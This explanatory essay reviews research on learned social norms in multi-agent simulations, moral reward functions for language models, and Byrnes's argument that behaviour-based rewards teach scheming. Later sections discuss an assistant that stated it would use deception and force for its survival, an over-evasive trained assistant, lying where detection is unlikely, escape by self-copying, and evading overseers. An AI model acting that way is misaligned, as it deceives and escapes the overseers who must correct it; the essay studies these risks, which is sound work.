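4. The agent earns a bonus for zapping someone its classifier marks as disapproved, and pays a penalty for zapping anyone else.
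5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on this extra reward together with the food the agent eats.

If $\Psi$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability of disapproval, the extra reward is

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the agent zaps and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if the agent zaps and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't zap} \end{cases}$$

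In most of the experiments, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$.

This formula rewards only norm enforcement and has no term for obeying a norm. Agents learn to comply because other agents zap them if they don't. One zap freezes its target for 25 steps. If a second zap follows soon enough, the target loses 10 points and disappears from the world for another 25 steps.

Agents in this design don't need to know one another's rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that human drivers can't publish their rewards but can show disapproval by honking. The agents do need to know which events are punishments, and that can be unclear. A driver may honk as a warning, and the simulated agents sometimes zap a rival just to reach its food.

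The classifier can turn a slight tendency into a rule. Suppose that early in training, agents zap free-riders on 10 of every 100 opportunities and workers on 2 of every 100, mostly by accident. Training gives all the zaps together the same weight as all the occasions when agents did not zap, so the classifier's estimate comes to about 0.64 for free-riders and 0.24 for workers. Without this weighting, both estimates would be below 0.5, and the classifier would label neither group as disapproved of. Agents now get a bonus for zapping free-riders and a penalty for zapping workers, so the gap should widen in the next batch of records. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

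### Agreeing on a berry that nobody prefers

The agents were tested in two worlds where a group has to settle on one of several ways to cooperate. In one, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant a berry patch in a different colour. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it fills, so the group benefits from planting a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Every agent also has an incentive to eat rather than plant. Agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, so others can see which agents have been planting and which colour they planted.

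The other world is a version of Cleanup with two types of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one type outweighs the other, and they don't grow at all if agents clean both types equally. An agent's colour also shows what it has been doing in this world.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups that had the classifier and its reward with groups that used the same learning algorithm alone. They ran the berry world 20 times and the cleaning world 10 times. In the berry world, groups with the classifier devoted more than half the field to one colour on average, and they earned more even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. In the cleaning world, groups with the classifier concentrated more on one type of pollution and again earned more. Total zaps stayed about the same in the berry world and rose in the cleaning world, so the gains came from a change in whom the agents zapped rather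 than from less zapping.

But some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers to red or green. A simplified calculation shows why a group might stay there. Suppose a colour's growth rate is proportional to its share of the field, a favourite berry is worth 2, and any other berry is worth 1:

| Field | Berries grown | Average value of a berry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of each colour | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
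| All blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All red or all green | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The blue norm is more than twice as good as no norm, but a third worse than a red or green one. An agent that tries to change the norm by planting red berries gains little, because a few red berries hardly grow and its neighbours zap it for planting them.

The extra reward therefore helped groups agree on a norm without helping them choose a good one. These norms were merely wasteful, but Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair ones. The formula does not distinguish punishing a free-rider from punishing a member of a despised minority if the group punishes both.

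In the cleaning world, results also depended on when the classifier stopped training. The researchers normally stopped it after 50 million steps. When they let it continue, the group's earnings rose sharply at first, then fell quickly. One possible reason is that once agents stop free-riding, no one punishes it, and the classifier stops labelling it as wrong. Stopping the training prevents this, but then the classifier can't follow a norm that changes later, which loses some of the flexibility that makes learned norms attractive.

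When agents learned only from punishments they saw themselves, they did better than agents without the classifier but worse than agents with the full records. This is probably the more realistic test, since few human groups keep a complete record of who punished whom. In another test, the researchers set both the bonus and the penalty at 0.9, less than the value of an apple, so an agent could profit from zapping a well-behaved neighbour if doing so won it an extra apple. Earnings dropped slightly but stayed above the baseline.

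The classifier also works from a single image, so it can learn only norms whose violations leave a visible trace, which lying and breaking a promise do not. In both worlds the trace is a change of colour, which Vinitsky and colleagues compare to chocolate on a child's face that shows who took the cookie.

### Why a pointless taboo can help

Many real norms seem to have no practical use, such as a rule that men must wear trousers and not skirts. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found that such rules can still benefit a group indirectly. Their agents forage for berries, one kind of which is poisonous. The poison acts after a delay, so an agent struggles to tell which berry made it ill.

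Köster and colleagues compared a world without taboos to one where eating the poisonous berry was taboo and other agents punished those who ate it. The designers wrote the rule by hand, and the agents didn't have to learn what counted as a violation. They report that agents learned to avoid the poison better when it was taboo. Punishment comes much sooner than illness, so the agent can more easily connect it with the berry, as with the envious agents' fines in Harvest.

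The researchers also examined what individual agents had learned, and found that agents learn to comply after others learn to enforce. An agent can't learn that eating a berry leads to punishment until others are good at punishing. Punishing takes practice, because an agent starts by moving randomly and has to learn to recognise a violator and act against it.

Köster and colleagues then made a harmless berry taboo as well. The group's overall returns improved further, even though agents gave up good food and punished one another for eating it. They explain that the extra taboo gives agents more opportunities to learn enforcement in general, which makes them better at enforcing the rule against poisonous berries. In a hypothetical example, if an agent meets a poison-eater in 5 of every 100 encounters and someone who broke the harmless taboo in another 20, adding the second rule raises its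 opportunities to practice from 5 to 25.

The benefit depends on enforcement being hard to learn. Agents that already knew how to recognise and punish a violator would gain nothing from practising and would still lose the food, so a designer who could build in those skills would have no reason to add pointless rules. The experiment shows that a group with a pointless taboo may do better than one without it, but it doesn't explain how a group comes to have such a rule, because the researchers chose the taboo themselves.

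People may need less practice of this kind because they can also learn by watching. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines metanorms, the informal rules for responding to norm violations, which vary a lot between societies. The study tests whether people who see others punish some violations can infer a general rule and apply it to new ones. If they can, enforcing one norm would help people enforce others, as Köster and colleagues propose for their agents.

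### A mood shaped by punishment

The agents in both experiments learned during their lifetimes. Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025), in *Normative Feeling*, let evolution do the work and asked whether punishment could shape an inherited trait, in this case mood. Their simulation begins with 100 agents that take turns to eat from a shared supply of food. Each agent has a preferred bite size, which its mood adjusts:

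$$\text{amount eaten} = \text{bite size} + \text{mood} \times w$$

The weight $w$ can be positive or negative. With a bite size of 0.6 and a bad mood of −0.4, an agent with $w = 0.5$ eats 0.4, while one with $w = -0.5$ eats 0.8. Mood depends on factors such as hunger, recent gains or losses of energy, and seeing others punished. Each factor has its own weight, and all the weights start at random values. Agents that collect enough energy reproduce, and their offspring inherit the weights with occasional mutations.

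In the competition condition, agents affect one another only by eating the shared food. In the punishment condition, each agent also looks at how much the previous ten agents ate and punishes any that ate more than it tolerates. The punished agent loses 0.6 units of energy, and the punisher loses 0.06.

Under competition, agents evolved to eat more when they were hungry or losing energy. Populations grew while food was plentiful, ate too much of it, and collapsed when the supply fell. Under punishment, the link between mood and eating reversed, so agents ate less when they were losing energy or saw others being punished. Where a loss of energy often means that others have just punished the agent, eating less is a sensible way to avoid more punishment, though it would be a strange response to hunger.

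To check that mood caused the change, Anagnou and colleagues artificially raised every agent's mood at intervals. On average, agents in the punishment condition ate more and punished more while their mood was high, though not every population responded the same way.

The effect on the groups' welfare was less clear. Only some populations with punishment avoided the collapse, and the published population graphs for that condition include only runs that evolved heavy punishment and conserved energy. Punishment also used up so much energy that these populations stayed very small. An agent whose bite offends all ten observers loses 6 units of energy, more than half of what it needs to reproduce.

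Anagnou and colleagues argue that punishment produces real norms because different populations settled on different amounts of eating. The variance between populations was 0.038 with punishment and 0.002 with competition, where nearly every agent became as greedy as possible. Some of that difference may be due to chance, which makes small populations drift apart. The agents within each punishing population also agreed less closely with one another than the competing agents did. An average agent lives for about 100 steps and the runs lasted 2,000, so some populations may still have been changing when the runs ended.

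Punishment might eventually become unnecessary. Once agents share a tendency to eat less in a bad mood, one agent could restrain another by making it feel bad, as people do by shouting, without taking any of its energy. But Anagnou and colleagues report no run in which punishment stopped after the mood had evolved. They warn that some agents might evolve to ignore such signals, and others might use them to make their neighbours eat less and then take the food. If punishment stopped, selection would probably also remove the restraint over many generations, because in the competition condition, where nobody punishes, agents that eat more have more offspring.

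Experiments with people suggest that messages about a norm work best when combined with punishment. In *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto and colleagues (2013) used a game in which players choose whether to contribute to a common fund and can punish, send messages or do both. Punishment improved cooperation when players combined it with messages about the norm. The researchers also built simulated agents whose willingness to contribute depends partly on their own gain and partly on how prominent the norm is, which changes with what they see others do.

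### Do people inherit a system for norms?

In Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, the motive to enforce norms is built in and compliance is learned. Researchers disagree about which of these, if either, is innate in people. In 2006, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that humans inherit two specialised mechanisms for handling norms, while the norms themselves come from culture. One mechanism detects norms in the surrounding culture and infers what they require. The other stores the resulting rules and motivates the person to follow them for their own sake and to punish violators. The philosopher Daniel Kelly has defended a similar view.

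Heyes reviews the evidence for this proposal and finds most of it inconclusive. Every known society has norms, but societies with similar problems and similar general intelligence might all have invented them. The importance of norms doesn't show that they have their own inherited mechanism, since reading is also important and is too recent to have one. Children as young as three protest when a puppet does something the wrong way, but by that age they have heard many adults' remarks about how people ought to behave.

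She also cites findings that people tend to confuse what is common with what is right, which a specialised system wouldn't lead one to expect. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listens to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some said it wasn't allowed. In a survey of 30 European countries, adults judged questionable acts, such as paying cash to avoid tax, more justifiable if they thought the acts were more common. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier estimates how likely an act is to be punished, so it doesn't treat an act as more acceptable just because everyone does it.

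Ordinary reinforcement learning could explain much of this without a specialized innate system. In several experiments that Heyes describes, adults rated faces or pieces of music and then learned whether other people agreed with them. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. A person who finds approval rewarding and disapproval unpleasant could learn most norms by trial and error. A defender of the innate system can reply that these experiments concern tastes, not rules, and that learning from approval still requires something to make approval rewarding, a role that Byrnes's Approval Reward would fill.

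Heyes thinks the automatic part of following norms comes from inherited, general learning processes that humans share with many animals. In her view, the explicit part, such as thinking and arguing about what people should do, is a cultural skill that children build through social interaction, much as they learn to read. She divides normative behavior into compliance, enforcement and commentary. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents comply and enforce, but they can't comment on a rule, for example by saying that it is unfair.

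It isn't clear how much of this an agent needs to count as following norms. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, a reply to Heyes, raises the case of female fruit flies that watch other females mate and then prefer males of the same colour. The preference spreads and becomes a local tradition, so these flies have norms if learned conformity is enough.

Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews define a norm as a pattern of conformity that a community maintains socially, and they think many psychological processes can maintain it. One person may queue because she fears a scolding, another from habit, and a third because he thinks queues are fair. The simulations fit this view quite well, since they produced norm-like behavior through a trained classifier, a hand-written taboo and an evolved mood. The differences still matter to a designer, because these three people would behave differently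 if the scolding stopped.

### Completing a pattern

Joel Leibo, who worked on both the classifier and the taboo experiments, has since proposed with colleagues a theory of appropriateness that gives reward a much smaller role. In this theory, people act by completing patterns, somewhat as a language model continues a text. They implicitly ask what a person like them does in a situation like this one, and then do it. A guest at a funeral speaks quietly because that is what guests at funerals do, and she needs no special reward to do so. Sanctions still help a group maintain its patterns, but individuals don't need a drive to follow norms in order to follow them.

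This explains how people follow many small conventions that nobody has ever punished them for breaking. It also fits the tendency to treat common behavior as right. Anagnou and colleagues retell a story about the psychologist Stanley Milgram that seems to support this explanation. Milgram asked his students to request strangers' seats on the subway, and most couldn't do it. When he tried it himself, he couldn't get the words out. One might expect roughly this of someone whose learned patterns contain no such request.

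But when Milgram finally took a seat, he felt so ashamed that he put his head between his knees and acted as if he were ill. Pattern completion doesn't obviously explain why breaking a trivial convention should feel so bad, but a theory based on learned disapproval does, even if no passenger had ever scolded him for that request.

The theory also has trouble explaining practices that are common but condemned. If most builders in a town take cash to avoid tax, a new builder who does what the others do will take cash too, even though he may know it is wrong. One could answer that people's condemnation of tax evasion is also part of the pattern, but then the theory needs to predict which part he will complete.

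An artificial agent that learns norms by pattern completion gets them from its training data instead of its reward function. The simulated agents started with random behavior and had no patterns to complete, so they needed a reward to learn anything. A language model has already learned many human patterns from text, so it might follow a norm that no programmer wrote down. But its norms come from an enormous body of writing that nobody has checked, which is not a compact specification. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that such material can be out of date. Children's stories from even ten years ago may reflect parenting norms that people have since abandoned, and a robot trained on them might perpetuate those norms.

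### When nobody can punish

A rule-following agent might be committed to the rule or only avoiding trouble. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* treats this as a matter of degree and suggests measuring how much compliance depends on outside rewards. Suppose two agents both obey a rule 95% of the time when others can punish them. If punishment becomes impossible and one agent's compliance drops to 20% while the other's drops to 90%, the second agent is much more committed to the rule.

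High group earnings in the berry and cleaning worlds don't show which kind of agent was trained, because punishment was always possible there. The reward formula suggests that the agents work only to avoid punishment. If the researchers disabled the punishment beams and continued training, an agent would lose nothing by free-riding, so it should gradually stop working.

The agent would keep zapping violators even if no third agent could see, because the bonus for zapping a disapproved agent comes from its own reward function. Such an agent could punish free-riders while free-riding whenever it was out of sight. People may be closer to the reverse, punishing mainly when someone is watching. Heyes cites field experiments in which people rarely accepted a loss to punish a stranger's violation when nobody was watching. They do so more often in laboratory games, where the experimenter is always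 watching. This suggests that people often enforce norms because they want to impress someone.

A designer could try to close the gap by applying the classifier to the agent's own behavior, so that the agent loses reward whenever it does something the classifier predicts the group would punish. This would work a little like Dan's imagined audience when he finds a wallet on an empty street. The agent would then have a reason to comply in private, at least with norms the classifier had learned correctly. It would have the same reason to follow a bad norm, so in a group that had settled on blue berries, it would keep planting blue even when nobody was there to punish it.

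## Short moral rewards for language models

Unlike the agents in the berry and cleaning worlds, a language model is trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing before it receives any reward. By the end of this stage, called pretraining, it can produce an apology, a threat or a polite refusal. A short reward therefore only has to make apologies more likely where they are appropriate, not teach the model what an apology is.

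### Selecting instead of teaching

When developers train a language model on a reward, they often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With the usual form of this penalty, the best policy gives each response $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the response's probability in the original model, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives considerate replies 10% of the time and curt ones 90% of the time. A considerate reply earns 1, a curt one earns 0, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The reward multiplies the weight of considerate replies by $e^4$, or about 55, and their share rises to 86%.

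That is a large change from a very short reward, but the reward can only multiply the probabilities that the original model gives to its responses. A response that the original model would never produce stays at zero. The reward also doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses that score the same. If one in ten of the replies it scores as considerate was actually flattery before training, one in ten will still be flattery afterward.

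### A penalty for betrayal

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried short hand-written rewards on Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google. The model played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which two players choose over and over between cooperating and defecting. Typical payoffs for one round are as follows, with the agent's points first:

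| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

One of the moral rewards is a rule. The agent loses 3 if it defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets 0. Another is utilitarian and adds up both players' payoffs in the current round, like the coin game's reward with $w = 1$. With the payoffs above, the agent's two choices are worth:

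| Reward | Other cooperated last round and does so again | Other defected last round and does so again |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Cooperate 3, defect 4 | Cooperate 0, defect 1 |
| Rule against betrayal | Cooperate 0, defect −3 | Cooperate 0, defect 0 |
| Sum of payoffs | Cooperate 6, defect 4 | Cooperate 4, defect 2 |

Both moral rewards favor cooperating with a player who cooperates. Against a player who always defects, the utilitarian reward still favors cooperating, so an agent trained on it is as easy to exploit as the one that always pays in the coin game. The rule-based reward is 0 for either choice against this player, so the agent will probably do whatever it was already inclined to do. The rule also fails to penalize the agent for betraying a player who defected last round but has now gone back to cooperating.

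Tennant and colleagues found that moral fine-tuning could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had developed earlier. When they tested their agents on four other games of the same general form, some of the moral strategies carried over.

It is hard to tell how much the model had learned about morality. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that generalization is difficult to prove because the training was long and the test games were similar to the training game. An agent that had only learned to pick the cooperative option would look principled in any game where cooperating is right. A game in which both players do best by defecting would be a better test, because a utilitarian should defect there. Tennant and colleagues also give caveats about the order of the tokens that stand for the two actions, which has no moral content. And with only two actions, a learner with no prior knowledge could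 have found the better one by trial and error, so success in the training game is weak evidence that the reward drew on what the model knew about betrayal. *MoralReason* proposes applying the reward to the model's moral reasoning, which would at least let developers see how it reached a decision.

Developers can also use a short formula without any reinforcement learning. Lu, Chen and Hansen, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), used a utility function to generate example answers and trained a model to copy them. Their moral agent gives half the weight to its own payoff and half to what it would get if the other player acted as it does. With the payoffs above and a cooperating partner, cooperating is worth 3 to this agent and defecting is worth

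$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.5$$

In trust games, the moral agent invested at a rate of 0.99 and reciprocated at a rate of 0.88. But in ultimatum games, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it, the selfish agent also proposed equal splits every time. Those proposals could serve its own interest if its partner were likely to reject anything less. As the responder, though, a purely selfish agent should accept any offer above zero, and this one accepted at a rate of only 0.56, so the model had apparently kept some of its earlier behavior.

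Those habits vary between models. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes how existing models, with no added moral reward, played games framed as moral choices. In a prisoner's dilemma about green production, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were fairly cooperative, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B rarely cooperated with any opponent. The same moral reward would have to change the second pair's behavior much more, and a designer who tested it only on the first pair might overestimate its effect.

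### One general principle or twenty specific ones

Written principles can cover far more than a choice between two moves. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model called the feedback model chooses the better of two responses according to a written principle. Developers train another network, the preference model, on many such choices, and its score becomes the reward. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines how detailed the principles have to be.

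Kundu and colleagues' specific constitution had 20 principles, four for each of five unwanted traits: a stated desire for power, a stated desire for self-preservation, a stated desire for self-replication, a tendency to take risks, and insistence on having an identity of one's own. Their general constitution had a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They worded it in nine ways and picked one at random for each comparison. In one version, the question is which response someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

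Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of questions, nearly all of which paired a harmless answer with a risky one. The general principle did almost as well as the specific ones on some traits. It did worst on insistence on identity, where it favored the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time; guessing would give 50%. They suggest that this trait is less closely connected to what is good for humanity. If so, a general principle works best for traits that human writing already connects to the good of humanity, and a designer who cares about an unusual trait should name it in a specific principle.

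The general principle worked on these traits only in the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters. Smaller models trained on the same comparisons did poorly on most of the traits but recognized ordinary harmful replies fairly well. The largest model's training didn't target ordinary harm, yet the model recognized it better than one trained partly on human judgments of harmfulness.

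Kundu and colleagues then used the preference models as rewards to fine-tune a 175-billion-parameter assistant that already had some helpfulness training. With the general principle alone, the assistant became evasive after about 250 steps. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it said that it wasn't designed to advise on such questions and recommended human experts. When the preference model was also trained on 97,706 human comparisons of helpfulness, the assistant stayed helpful. It was nearly as harmless as one trained on Anthropic's usual constitution, and it expressed much less interest in power or survival.

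These are good results for nine sentences, but the designers also supplied the human comparisons, another 97,706 machine-written questions about unwanted traits, and a very large model to interpret the sentences. The trait results also cover only the assistant's statements. Kundu and colleagues don't claim that it has desires, and they leave open whether removing those statements makes a system safer.

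They call it a "potentially huge problem" that the AI decides what "good for humanity" means, since its interpretation depends on its pretraining text and is likely to vary by language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to notice before a system is in use. It also suggests that written constitutions could be a way to align AI democratically, which seems plausible because ordinary people can read and debate nine sentences, though they can't debate an interpretation that nobody has written down.

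More recently, *C3AI* (2025) systematically reduced 58 of Anthropic's constitutional principles to 15 and trained a model on them. Four of the 15 are about cultural sensitivity, so even the reduced list spells out something that "good for humanity" leaves to the interpreter. The same selection method, applied to 185 principles from various sources, kept 14, including "Influence Maximization" and "Risk Embrace". A designer might not want either of these, judging by their names, so someone still has to review the selected principles.

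### Yes-or-no questions with weights

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted to leave the interpreter less discretion. Working at OpenAI, they split a safety policy into propositions that a language model, the grader, can judge true or false. Examples are "the response contains a short apology" and "the response criticizes the user's request". The reward is

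$$R(p,c) = R_{\text{help}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the user's request, $c$ is the response, and $R_{\text{help}}$ is a score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Most of the $\phi_i$ are the grader's probabilities that the propositions are true, and the $w_i$ are weights. Suppose someone asks for help with a crime. With made-up weights of +1.5 for refusing, −1 for being judgmental and −2 for complying, three possible responses score:

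| Response | Helpfulness score | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the instructions | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Refuses and scolds the user | 0.6 | +1.5 − 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Refuses politely | 0.5 | +1.5 | 2.0 |

The helpfulness score alone would have put the criminal instructions first. In practice, a program adjusts the weights until the totals rank sample responses as the policy requires. There were only about 20 weights for each type of request, and fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

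Mu and colleagues compared this reward with training on helpfulness alone and with training that added people's safety ratings. Human evaluators, who didn't know which model had written each response, produced these results:

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
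| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards had the highest combined score, but the ranking depends on treating both kinds of error as equally serious. With equal numbers of each kind of request, the model trained on human ratings is preferable if an unsafe answer is considered more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. The evaluators were members of the research team, and they judged that only 70 of the requests called for a firm refusal.

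The rules saved a lot of human work, since the researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand to check and improve the grader's instructions. The human ratings also had problems. For people at risk of self-harm, some raters favored replies that gave a US hotline number, which is no use in other countries. The first model trained on human ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation because the data had too few examples of bad refusals.

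Changing the grader's size gives the clearest evidence of how much depends on the interpreter. The smallest grader judged the propositions correctly 44% of the time, the next two 68% and 75%, and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, 94%. In a separate comparison with the policy model held fixed, larger graders led to fewer needless refusals. The same rules therefore produced different rewards depending on the grader. By the standard applied to other reward functions, the propositions and weights are compact, but the detector is one of the largest programs of its time.

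### Does the good conduct come from imitation or from reward?

These experiments somewhat support the view that a compact reward is enough once a model has the necessary knowledge. Preference models trained on a single idea about humanity's good learned to recognize harms that nobody had listed. Mu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone made a model somewhat safer, even though the training data included no safety examples. They suspect that the data encouraged politeness, which tends to go with safe behavior. If good traits tend to occur together, a designer may need to reward only a few of them.

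In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes instead thinks that language models behave well mainly because they imitate people. In pretraining, training on a word that a person wrote in a certain context directly makes the model more likely to write that word in that context. He says that nothing similar happens in human brains, because people copy others only when they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, and avoid it if a person they despise does.

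To show how much pretraining contributes, he guesses at a model's chance of producing a correct proof for a hard mathematics problem. He puts it at $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Measured in bits, pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, or 95%. These guesses are about mathematics, not kindness, but someone who thinks compact rewards suffice could accept them. The disagreement is about whether the model's good conduct will survive as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks grows.

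Byrnes argues that feedback may not favor lasting kindness over kindness that would turn to betrayal given an opportunity. Suppose the lasting kind makes up 45% of a pretrained model's behavior, the treacherous kind 5%, and rude or incoherent behavior the other 50%. Feedback removes the rude or incoherent half, which leaves 90% lasting kindness and 10% treacherous. The ratio stays at nine to one because whoever gives the feedback can't tell the two kinds apart. Byrnes finds this ratio fairly reassuring, since people who act kindly in human writing seldom turn out to be plotting something. Training on checkable tasks, however, rewards whatever succeeds. If the treacherous kind gained a twofold advantage in each of five rounds of such training, its share would rise from 10% to 78%.

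The conclusion depends on that advantage, which nobody has measured. Byrnes relies partly on a general argument about ruthless planning and partly on reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones. Some of the cheating arose in faulty training environments that rewarded it, and he expects developers to fix those environments. He doesn't know whether better training could increase competence without making models less kind. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he declines to predict whether language models' good conduct will last, partly because he doesn't expect them to lead to AGI.

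Experiments so far provide only indirect evidence. The games in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models tested differ in many other ways. DeepSeek-R1, whose developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to teach it reasoning, cooperated little, which fits Byrnes's view. But Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, also cooperated little, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, was among the more cooperative.

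Kundu and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Their assistant trained only for helpfulness wrote that it would use deception, and force if necessary, to keep something it needed for survival. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness may therefore have brought out an unwanted tendency, although the pretrained model might have given the same answer. Training on the general principle then mostly removed such statements. Tennant and colleagues likewise used a moral reward to undo a selfish strategy, but later training on the game's payoffs could presumably bring the strategy back. If so, a short moral reward would have to stay in place throughout training.

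A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same moral reward, then give each copy a different amount of training on checkable tasks without that reward. If the copies with more task training behaved steadily worse, even when cheating on the tasks brought no benefit, Byrnes's concern would be much stronger. If behavior stayed about the same across copies, the case for compact rewards would be stronger, at least for models first trained on human text.

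Neither result would be much evidence about an agent that learns without imitation, such as the brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects. When such an agent sees Ahmed standing in a queue, it learns that people who queue get ice cream, but it doesn't start wanting to wait its turn. It will join the queue only if it already wants ice cream. A short reward could select politeness in a language model because the model had already learned it from the writing of millions of people, but this agent would have no learned polite behavior to select from.

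## Why rewards for visible behaviour can teach concealment

An agent that doesn't start from human writing has to get its honesty from its reward. A reward function can penalise lies, but only those that something detects. Steven Byrnes thinks this limitation ruins nearly every reward function that researchers have proposed for very capable agents, including most of the short ones.

### Lying where nobody checks

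Suppose a lie gains an agent 1 point and a detected lie costs it 10. An overseer checks half of the agent's conversations closely and catches 59% of the lies there, but catches only 1% in the other half. That is 30% overall, so the average lie changes the agent's reward by $1 - 0.3 \times 10 = -2$. An agent that can't tell the two halves apart should learn to be honest everywhere. For an agent that can, a lie is worth

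$$1 - 0.59 \times 10 = -4.9 \quad\text{(checked)} \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.01 \times 10 = +0.9 \quad\text{(unchecked)}$$

and it should learn to lie in the unchecked half.

A penalty above 100 would make those lies score worse than telling the truth too, but real detectors also flag some true statements. If this one flags 1% of true statements in the unchecked half, honest and dishonest agents lose the same amount to the penalty on average, so lying still scores 1 point more however large the penalty is.

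In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes puts almost all existing reward functions in the behaviour-based class. A game score belongs there, and so does a reward model trained on people's ratings, because it sees only the text that the language model produces. (A bonus for novelty is an exception, since it depends on what the agent already knows.) His argument has roughly these premises:

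1. The reward depends only on visible behavior and its effects. *This can be true for any learner.*
2. Some rule-breaking escapes detection and raises the agent's reward. *This can also be true for any learner.*
3. The agent can tell when it is likely to get caught. *A modest learner can use obvious cues, but only a very capable one could recognise a well-disguised trap.*
4. The agent's desires come to fit the reward closely, so it learns to dislike getting caught and not to dislike breaking rules. *A moderately capable learner is enough.*
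5. The agent extends this attitude from small violations it has tried to large ones it has only imagined. *This needs a very capable learner that plans ahead.*

The conclusion is that the agent will behave well when it might get caught, but would do serious harm if it were confident of getting away with it. Byrnes calls this scheming, even if the agent never gets such an opportunity.

He restates the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. There he limits it to systems that get their abilities by searching for plans that achieve their goals. He doesn't expect ruthlessness by default from a language model that mostly imitates people.

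The step from small violations to large ones is the least certain. Byrnes supports it by pointing out that a copy of the agent running free on the internet would help with almost any goal. An agent that wanted to write a great scientific paper could use the copy to buy computing power, run experiments and hire ghostwriters. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often misses the best strategy.

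In the comments, Byrnes compares the agent to a small boy who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and then says he would like to go to space. It is easy to stop the boy from going to space, but to stop him from wanting to, someone would have to keep him off every hill and tree. The comparison makes the step plausible but doesn't show how likely it is. Most children who get away with stealing a biscuit don't grow up wanting to rob banks, though Byrnes would attribute that to their social drives.

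### Traps, better overseers and shorter horizons

Byrnes argues that an agent could learn "don't lie unless nobody will notice" even though "don't lie" is simpler, because learning algorithms already handle exceptions like this. For example, a game-playing program can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue.

Developers could also set traps that look like chances to misbehave unseen, and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes imagines a prisoner whose guards have punished him harshly for several failed escapes. If a riot left the gate open and a bus was waiting outside, he would still get on it, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail and not that escaping is bad. Byrnes therefore favors using traps to check an agent but not to make it good. His example is a little unfair, since the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished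 him. An agent punished from its first small violation might never develop such a strong wish.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has said he is most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter along with the agent. Byrnes answered that AI assistants helping to oversee the agent would still miss something. A commenter objected that the assistants don't need to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. He also complained that Byrnes assumes that hostile AIs are perfectly capable while helpful ones are flawed.

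The commenter has a point. In the example above, an overseer who caught a little over 10% of lies, with no false alarms, would leave the agent with nothing to gain by lying. But the overseer would have to reach that rate in every kind of conversation the agent can recognise. The first overseer caught 30% of lies on average, but the agent still gained by lying in half of the conversations.

The same discussion raised the point that training rewards an agent only for results within some limited period, so a secret bid for power that succeeds years later would never be rewarded. Byrnes replies that agents that plan aren't limited in this way, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a method called MONA, which keeps an agent's incentives short-term and relies on an overseer's approval to account for longer-term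 effects. Byrnes rejects it mainly because he thinks it would limit the agent's abilities too much.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

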